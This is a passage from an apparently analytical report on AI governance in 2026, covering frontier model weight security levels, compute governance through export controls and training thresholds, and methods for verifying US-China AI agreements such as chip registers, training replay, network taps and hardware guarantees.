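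Even at SL3, some work remains. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside security analysis of Anthropic's report of the same name, points out that one form of internal monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, its target date for a major hardening of its internal systems.

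Anthropic has also tried something closer to SL5. In May 2026 it postponed a project on isolated networks to concentrate on general hardening, and said it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and had looked into the systems that would take longest to change before it could work air-gapped (with no connection to outside networks). Most of the effort went into measuring how much productivity would fall, and Anthropic did not concentrate on physical security of the same standard. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It was probably right to put general hardening first, since an expensive isolated network is of little use if a copy of the weights is stored somewhere less secure.

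There have been several known thefts and leaks:

- RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.
- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system.
- A Google engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design out of the company, according to Thiergart.

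None of these was a known theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. This is only slightly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A legal duty to report thefts would help. Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorised copying of weights as a "critical safety incident" in its proposals for AI legislation.

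### Criminals and states

Developers have commercial reasons to keep out criminals. Their models are expensive to train, and a thief could sell them or help a competitor. A business customer may also refuse to give its data to a company that amateurs can hack. SL1, SL2 and much of SL3 resemble what other technology companies already do, so a developer can buy a lot of the protection and hire people who have provided it before.

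Developers have much weaker reasons to keep out states. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, which doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. And some of what SL5 requires, such as classified knowledge of foreign agencies' methods, can't be bought.

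It therefore makes sense to divide "prevent theft" into several requirements:

| Requirement | Who is working on it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights from criminals and insiders (about SL3) | Developers' security teams | Mostly owned, with some gaps in monitoring |
| Keep weights from standard state operations (SL4) | The same teams | Partly owned |
| Design defences against top-priority state operations (SL5) | SL5 Task Force, RAND | Owned, with early designs published |
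| Build and run SL5 facilities for training and research | Anthropic has prototyped its main workflows | No clear owner at the scale needed |
| Protect algorithmic insights | Developers, using RAND's framework if they choose | Probably weaker than for weights |

(Keeping AI agents inside their test environments is another requirement, although many of the same controls help with it.)

Protection may also come too late. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its hardening target is some months after that, and the Task Force's option for SL5 is at least a year after. A commenter on *The Checklist* argued that even SL4 would be too low for early systems like these. If Anthropic's early date and the commenter are both right, the most dangerous period will start before anyone has adequate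 protection. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the security work was already about three years late.

### Objections and replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars, and wants the US government to own them and private partners to help operate them. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that only run trained models, which would limit the loss if the design failed. Staffing is a problem for small developers, one of whom told Painter that a team of about 30 might have to stop its research entirely to work on security. Painter doesn't have a full answer, but he thinks cheaper and simpler tools would help a great deal. Small developers might also be able to rent space in a facility someone else has secured.

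Strict security may also slow research. Engineers who can't see each other's work will miss ideas and repeat mistakes, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to cause more of this than protecting weights. Thiergart agrees that traditional government methods would not suit AI companies. Security clearances take too long, many essential researchers aren't US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants new methods that allow for these constraints.

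Nevo answers that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't slow anybody down, because a developer need not use them until a model is dangerous enough. This is true of developing the tools, but a developer that needs six months to activate SL5 must either start before it has the dangerous model or leave that model exposed (or unused) while it catches up. Somebody also has to decide to activate SL5, at a time when delay would be very expensive. Frontier safety policies were supposed to settle this in advance, but a company can rewrite its own policy. A commitment to activate SL5 at a particular point, enforced by someone outside the company, should probably have its own row on the map.

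Thiergart argues that rivals have more reason to sabotage each other when they are level, particularly once AI systems do much of the research and losing a few weeks could decide who leads. She is answering people who doubt that theft will matter much if Chinese developers catch up and publish their weights. Other countries with capable hackers would also still have reasons to attack. If she is right, developers will need different defences as well as stronger ones, because limiting outgoing data does not stop an attacker who wants to corrupt a model rather than copy it.

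Finally, secrecy can hinder outside oversight. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full text only to its full-time employees, its board and a trust that helps govern the company. The public can't tell whether the missing parts describe strong or weak defences. Strict compartmentalisation might also leave employees knowing too little to raise a concern.

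The usual reply is that a few trusted outsiders can see what the public can't. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, covers how to arrange this access for evaluators. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators and has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support deeper access. This could work, but each evaluator is another person an intelligence agency might recruit, so evaluators would need the same vetting and controls as staff. If the developer does the vetting, it can keep out evaluators it finds inconvenient. A government or another independent body would be a better choice, but it would need enough staff to vet people quickly.

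## Worked case: governing AI through computing power

Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute, meaning chips and time on them, and the only way around this is to steal the weights of a finished model. Around 2018, researchers began to suggest that governments could use this need for compute to influence who builds the most capable systems. Governments have since adopted several of the researchers' ideas, though often for reasons that have little to do with safety.

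### Why chips are easier to control than code

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, called hardware "one tangible point of control" because its production is more centralised and easier to monitor than software or data. He expected export controls to play a significant part. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because researchers could find methods that need less computing power, and worries about access to chips would give them a reason to look for them.

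Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had increased more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI took this as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. Compute was growing nearly twelvefold a year, which no budget can sustain for long, and later data showed a doubling time of about six months. Both sides could agree that leading developers need enormous numbers of chips, which matters more for governance than their disagreement does.

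The fullest version of the argument is by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They give four properties that make compute governable:

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. One estimate found only about 140 data centres in the world above 100 megawatts in 2023.
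- **Excludability.** Two people can't use the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut a user off. Nobody can take back an algorithm that others have downloaded.
- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and measure their speed. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.
- **Concentrated supply.** In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

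Few customers buy at this scale, either. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim guessed that probably fewer than 30 actors in the world were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

These properties help much more with governing a model's training than its use. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, which are easy to overlook. A satellite photograph can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

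### The first researchers

Around 2020, only a handful of people worked on governing AI through computing power. Several of them were at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank founded with a philanthropic grant. Saif Khan studied the chip supply chain there, and Ben Buchanan wrote a paper that described AI as the product of data, algorithms and compute.

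Heim, an electrical engineer, entered the field through a research trial at Stanford with a mentor from CSET. He spent about 300 hours on *Transformative AI and Compute*, published in October 2021, and found the body of research on compute trends "fairly small". He noticed that people in AI governance agreed on restricting less cautious actors' access to compute more than they agreed on most other things. He also thought it fairly likely that governments would further restrict exports of AI hardware in the coming decades, and the United States did so a year later.

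The earliest headcount, for mid-2023, comes from 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, which estimated that about 10–20 full-time-equivalent workers were in compute governance and another 3–12 were forecasting AI progress from hardware trends. Erich Grunewald, who wrote it, asked around, added up the people he knew of and raised the upper end to allow for those he had missed. He counted only people focused on existential risk, so neither figure includes officials who worked on chip controls because of concerns about China.

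By then several organizations were doing this work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) employed Heim. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), both influential in Washington, hired people to work on chips and AI policy. Epoch AI grew out of a project to estimate how much compute had gone into notable models. IAPS, which employed Grunewald and published *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*, had a compute governance team. Sastry and Heim wrote the 2024 paper with 17 others, and of those 19 people, five worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI.

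Others had gone into government. Khan joined the National Security Council to work on semiconductors and AI, and later became the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile from IFP, the think tank where he now works. Buchanan and CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, went to the White House.

### Four instruments

**Export controls.** On 7 October 2022 the United States prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, along with much of the equipment and software for making them. The rules did not cover gaming chips. Some of the crucial machinery comes from Japan and the Netherlands, which had not yet agreed to join the controls, so American suppliers risked losing sales to foreign competitors.

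The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023. In January 2025 it added limits on chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew those limits in May. The controls on China remain, though President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. BIS also has too few agents to enforce the remaining controls.

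**Training-compute thresholds.** A threshold triggers duties for developers who exceed it, rather than capping the size of a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share their safety test results. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

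Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws still use computing thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

**Customer checks.** A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. Biden's order therefore directed American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when the order was revoked. The rules covered only foreign customers, so American providers would not have had to check American developers.

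Such checks don't require reading a customer's data. Heim pointed out that providers already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they use this information to calculate the bill.

Export officials lose track of a chip after it ships. One remedy is to have the chip answer a coded query from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Queries from several servers can narrow the area further. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips, and later that year Nvidia developed optional software for checking location. But knowing where a chip is doesn't tell officials who is renting it.

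### Safety or rivalry

People with links to AI safety were close to the 2022 decision. According to the WIRED feature *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Matheny and another White House official, Tarun Chhabra, raised the subject over breakfast with Alan Estevez, the new head of BIS. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* repeats a description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the controls. By October 2023 Matheny was running RAND, and he told staff that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His claim is weak evidence of how much those analyses changed, because he was praising his own organisation.

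Most of the political push for the export controls came from rivalry with China. In *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, Ambrose (2022) also calls Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the controls. Both parties in Congress welcomed them and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Even Khan, while at CSET, testified to the Senate on strategic competition with China. A Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China policy (2026) covers the controls under technology competition and discusses AI safety in a separate chapter.

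The safety-minded researchers probably had more influence on the timing and the choice of target. *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, notes that the controls came a month before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies were convinced that more compute would reliably produce stronger systems. Someone in government must have taken the idea seriously early. Safety researchers can also claim more credit for the customer checks, which Heim and Janet Egan, among others, had proposed before Biden's order.

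On a requirement map, "limit access to large amounts of compute" would therefore look well staffed, with a federal bureau and both parties behind it. But its owners are mostly pursuing a different goal from the one Heim described in 2021, and the rules reflect that:

| Instrument | What a safety aim calls for | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep careless developers in any country from getting large amounts of compute | Rules aimed mainly at China, however careful the developer |
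| Thresholds | Safety duties for every developer of very large models | Duties in the EU and California; the federal order is gone |
| Customer checks | Checks on all very large customers | Proposed rules that covered only foreign customers |
| Chip location | Knowledge of all large stocks of chips, including domestic ones | Proposals aimed at smuggling |

A reckless American company can still buy as many chips as it can afford. The government can also trade the controls away in negotiations with China, because the president may decide that a concession on chips serves the national interest. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which makes cooperation on safety harder.

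Still, a few dozen researchers could never have created export controls on this scale alone. Because of the rivalry with China, there are now officials who understand the supply chain, legal definitions of an AI chip, and some experience of enforcement. A safety policy could reuse all of these, for instance to monitor compute under an international agreement. A map-maker should put "keep advanced chips from China" and "keep large amounts of compute from reckless developers" in separate rows, because the second is still mostly unowned.

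### Can a threshold keep up with better algorithms?

If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The amount of computing a dollar buys also doubles every two to two and a half years. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six months, so matching a $100 million model would cost $1 million after about three and a half years. In the 2023 interview, Rob Wiblin thought governments might be able to restrict access for only five or ten years.

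Heim replied that leading developers benefit from better algorithms too, and that their compute had been doubling every six months. New dangers should therefore appear first in the models of a few large developers, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Regulators can also move a threshold, or replace it with direct tests of what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues suggest.

The reply is convincing for dangers that a stronger defender can fix in time, such as software flaws, but much less so for biological weapons. If a model with a certain level of ability can help someone make one, the danger grows as models at that level get cheaper, even if Google has a far better model. Lowering the threshold to keep up would eventually mean monitoring ordinary computers.

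### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece, argues that they do. It reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The increase is weak evidence by itself, because demand for AI chips has risen nearly everywhere. But a ban on the best foreign chips gives Chinese buyers a strong reason to buy domestic ones.

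Chhabra answers, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that China's drive for independence dates from the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Chris McGuire, who also worked at the National Security Council, has argued that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, and discusses common objections to the controls in *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. Both men are defending a policy their office helped make, but the limits on chipmaking equipment are a real obstacle for Huawei.

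Even if the controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking, they could be worth it, because they give the United States more control now in exchange for less later. That is a good trade if the most dangerous systems arrive within a few years, but a bad one if they arrive in 2040, when China may no longer need foreign chips.

### Who controls the controllers?

A government that controls who gets compute can favour its friends. Licensing large training runs could also keep new companies out, and established ones might come to dominate the regulator. Foreign governments have a similar worry. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* quotes a critic who thought banning exports to China made sense but found limits on 120 other countries harder to justify.

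To their credit, Sastry and colleagues take the risk seriously, even though five of them worked for OpenAI, which might have gained from such barriers. They would exempt small-scale computing, review the rules periodically and give people procedural protection against misuse. They also discuss requiring several parties to consent to large training runs, so that no party could start a dangerous run alone. Heim has suggested an international "compute bank", a set of jointly managed data centres that would give responsible developers access.

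Supporters can add that compute is already concentrated, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China, and that public oversight might restrain these companies. But most of the proposed protections depend on the government that holds the power behaving well. Shared consent and the compute bank would divide that power, but they remain proposals. A country could adopt all four instruments and become safer from foreign misuse of AI while making it easier for its own leaders to seize power.

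## Worked case: verifying international agreements on AI

An agreement between the United States and China requires both to accept limits on themselves, unlike export controls, which the United States could impose without China's consent. Each side will want proof that the other is keeping to the limits. Verification means checking this without relying on trust. Researchers have been proposing ways to verify AI agreements since about 2020, but as of late 2026 most are still designs, and only a few teams seem to be building prototypes.

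### Catching cheats without reading their secrets

A country that slows its own developers while a rival secretly continues falls behind, and may still suffer the disaster it was trying to prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one state guards against this and another doesn't, the careful state faces the same threat and has a weaker AI industry.

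Foreign inspectors could check compliance by reading the code, training data and weights, but that would give a rival everything the developer's security team is trying to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a party is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Looking at a data centre from outside isn't enough either. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data.

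Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Shavit is hopeful about verifying AI agreements because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked how countries use centrifuges under a 1970 treaty. Unlike uranium, however, a finished AI model can be copied without a trace by anyone who holds it.

### Treaties came before the tools

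*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, dates the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities and think tanks. The researchers asked experts in security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable. In 2023 Shavit wrote that rivals doing large training runs might all prefer to be more careful but have no way to tell whether the others were being as careful. He proposed a design for verifying these runs and listed unsolved problems.

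Progress on verification was slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 review for MIRI by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, found that the vast majority of the approaches it examined would need years of research before anyone could use them. Baker and colleagues counted only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025, and wrote that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. A few months later, MIRI published a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training. Scher worked on both the review and the treaty, so MIRI knew what was missing. He and Thiergart think inspectors with enough access can often stand in for technology that doesn't exist yet, but it is unclear whether governments would grant that access.

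### Counting the chips

The simplest method needs almost no new technology. Each country declares the data centres that hold its AI chips, and a register records who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the chips is there, and install cameras to show whether any are removed. New chips are fairly easy to add to the register, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running within a year.

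This would detect a country that moved or sold declared chips, but wouldn't show what the chips were computing. It would also miss undeclared chips. Millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of them. It might be possible to find a hidden site with more than 50,000 chips, but they doubt that inspectors could reliably find smaller ones. Small sites matter because several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

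### Replaying part of the training

Shavit's scheme is meant to show what registered chips have been doing. It has five steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The copy goes into the developer's own storage. A short fingerprint of it, known as a hash, stays on the chip or goes to a server the inspectors trust.
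2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They check each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer produces the transcript that explains each hash. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the training and rerun them, starting from one saved copy of the weights and checking that they arrive at roughly the next one. (Tiny hardware errors prevent an exact match.)
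5. The rerun takes place on a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors learn whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run broke a rule, but don't see the data or the model.

The timing in step 1 has to be random, because otherwise a developer could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. With a genuine transcript, inspectors can check how much compute the run used, whether the data contained hacking code, or how well the model does on a test of dangerous abilities.

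The main weakness is forgery. Shavit borrowed step 4 from "proof of learning", a method for proving who trained a model, and researchers have already fooled versions of it. A government that breaks a treaty is harder to catch than someone who falsely claims a model, because it knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. It could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run start from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate. He also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But he had no provably secure method and left finding one to later work.

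Even with a perfect test for forgeries, the scheme wouldn't cover small training runs or the use of finished models. Some chips would also have to be exempt until somebody found a straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A training run reaches the agreed limit, and the developer secretly continues it for another year on 4,030 of the chips, adding about 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. Only snapshots from this second year count as evidence, because earlier snapshots would be the same if the developer had stopped at the limit.

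A chip picked at random has a 4.03% chance of having taken part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, at random times, the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 0.95. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038, and *n* inspections spread over the year find it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.038)ⁿ

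| Inspections a year | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|
| 12 | 37% |
| 60 | 90% |
| 120 | 99% |

With 100,000 chips, five inspections a month are enough for a 90% chance of catching the run. Smaller runs take more inspections to catch. If the run needed only 314 chips for a year, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips for the same chance. Shavit also considered a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations among them would take roughly 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

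All this assumes that the chips used for the prohibited run are on the register. If they aren't, inspectors won't find the run even if they check every registered chip.

### Watching the cables and the power supply

Other designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that copies, hashes and time-stamps all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that the work it declared would have produced that traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by MIRI, checks only random samples of the records to keep the cost down. It reruns the sampled work on several kinds of trusted machine, in case one has a hidden flaw.

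Network taps can be installed in existing data centres, a big advantage over anything that needs new chips. nacicankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they can be installed at different levels of a network, so they can record traffic both within a data centre and with the outside world. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

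Power meters can provide a second check, because the work an operator declares should account for the electricity its chips used. Scher and Thiergart think a workload would be difficult to identify from its power use if a state were disguising it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of honest work. Experiments have begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, and it cites a set of recordings in which training is hidden inside declared serving (running a finished model for users).

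Scher and Thiergart also like the cruder method of limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for sending text to users, but too slow for a large training run spread over many such groups. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but wouldn't have to see any code.

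### Building the rules into the hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. Both sit inside an enclosure, and breaking it open disables the chip. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the work the chip's owner has declared, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to, so it can stop violations as well as detect them. Governments can agree on new rules later and load them as an update. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites a 2025 report on FlexHEGs commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

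Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for the main design. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, and inspectors could then fit it to existing chips. Each country would still have to believe that the other hadn't planted a hidden weakness in the processor or the enclosure. A device that can switch off a rival's chips would give a lot of power to whoever controlled it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

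### Relying on people

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and can reveal things the other methods miss, such as a secret data centre. How well they work depends on how many people have to know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose 500 people know, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 92%, but with 50 people it falls to 22%. In practice their decisions wouldn't be independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens most of them.

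Staff interviews and ordinary espionage have similar strengths and weaknesses. Espionage doesn't need the other side's consent, but a third country can't easily check what an intelligence agency claims to have found.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How near it is to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Declared chips that move or disappear | What the chips compute; undeclared chips | Under a year, if countries admit inspectors |
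| Snapshots and replay | Large forbidden training runs on registered chips | Small runs, copied models, hidden chips, perhaps good forgeries | Design with unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Hidden data centres | Early prototypes |
| Power sensors | Work that doesn't match the electricity used | Small or well-disguised jobs | Experiments |
| FlexHEGs | Forbidden work on any chip that has one | Chips without one; planted weaknesses | Two to five years |
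| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams | Ready now |

### The weakest check decides

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that inspectors must confirm: the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, they have the properties the rules require, the known data centres did nothing else, and there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in known data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, a sensible cheat will use a hidden one, and raising the 90% to 99% will not make that cheat more likely to be caught.

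The new designs also help least with hidden data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the network-tap paper, excludes undeclared computing from its scope. The draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* does the same, and when a reader objected, its author agreed that the problem was very important but thought the solutions were more political than technical. Intelligence agencies may well be working on it, but an outsider can't tell how much effort they are making. On a requirement map, "find hidden AI data centres" should have its own row, probably marked "unknown".

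### How long it would take and what it would cost

Researchers have produced surveys of verification methods faster than they have produced verification devices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce agreements, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the IAEA's tools one by one. Before he led the 2025 report, Mauricio Baker had drawn lessons from nuclear arms control, including that inspectors could watch chip factories much as they watch nuclear fuel plants, with cameras on the key machines. The 2025 report, citing that work among others, adds that states have historically insisted on checks that don't leak security secrets.

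Scher and Thiergart say MIRI's estimates of development time are quick ones in which they have low confidence. The estimates also assume political support on the scale of the American response to 9/11. If such an effort had started when Scher and Thiergart published in late 2024, the first FlexHEGs might be arriving about now. No such effort started, so most of the estimated two to five years still lies ahead, and FlexHEGs would probably arrive well after Anthropic's early-2027 date for automated research.

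They rate the FlexHEG as "medium" in feasibility, which means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. At the illustrative $500,000 per researcher used earlier, that would cost at most $100 million. Manufacturing and installing the devices would take thousands more people. Shavit's scheme also has running costs, because developers must pause their chips, store enormous transcripts and pay for reruns. He expects they would accept a 1% addition to the cost of training much more easily than 20%.

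In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine five families of possible agreements. They think workable ways to verify AI agreements exist, though detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political obstacles. They also argue that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

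### Who is building prototypes

Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of H200 chips and reruns some of the chips' work. It also works on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory, and it supplied the equipment that other researchers used for the H200 measurements. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H200 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is valuable because a suspicious government would have little reason to trust a method that only its inventors had tested.

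These descriptions are Amodo's, and it has an interest in making the field look busy. Its post gives no staff numbers or budget for either company, so a map-maker would have to ask them. Author lists give a rough idea of how many people work in the wider field, but the same names recur, so adding the teams together gives too high a total. The paper by Harack and colleagues has 27 authors from many institutions, including Scher, Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the FlexHEG report, and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the report with Baker. Thiergart, Scher's co-author on the review, also co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In late 2026, the step "design verification methods" has owners, but work on "build and test them to a standard that rival governments would trust" has only begun.

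### A letter from the developers

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter says "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Within a day it had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

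The signatories wanted the option to slow down but didn't ask for a pause. They also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment.

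In the letter, the people whose work inspectors would examine publicly named the missing step, which makes that step much harder for a government to dismiss. But they set no budget or deadline, and they asked somebody else to do the work.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing the talks but changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

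At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House didn't say when the channel would start or which incidents it would cover. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun but the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to a speech relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release.

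None of this is verification. An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, and a country that is breaking an agreement won't report that. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that to set up the channel, both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably need dedicated technical staff as well. Staff who learned to exchange sensitive information this way could later help with verification, though that would be a new task.

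### Tools first or political will first?

Some people want to build verification tools now because, they argue, governments won't commit to anything they can't check. Scher and Thiergart say verification has helped bring about agreements before, and cite a study of the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Baker and colleagues argue more modestly that the work done beforehand will determine whether governments, when they become interested, find a few unfinished ideas or a set of tested tools.

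Others see politics as the real obstacle. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations can support at present. If he is right, even a perfect network tap would change very little this year. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, proposes getting around this problem by starting with American rules and aiming to extend them abroad later. Many verification tools work equally well on a country's own companies, so domestic rules would create demand for them before there is an international agreement.

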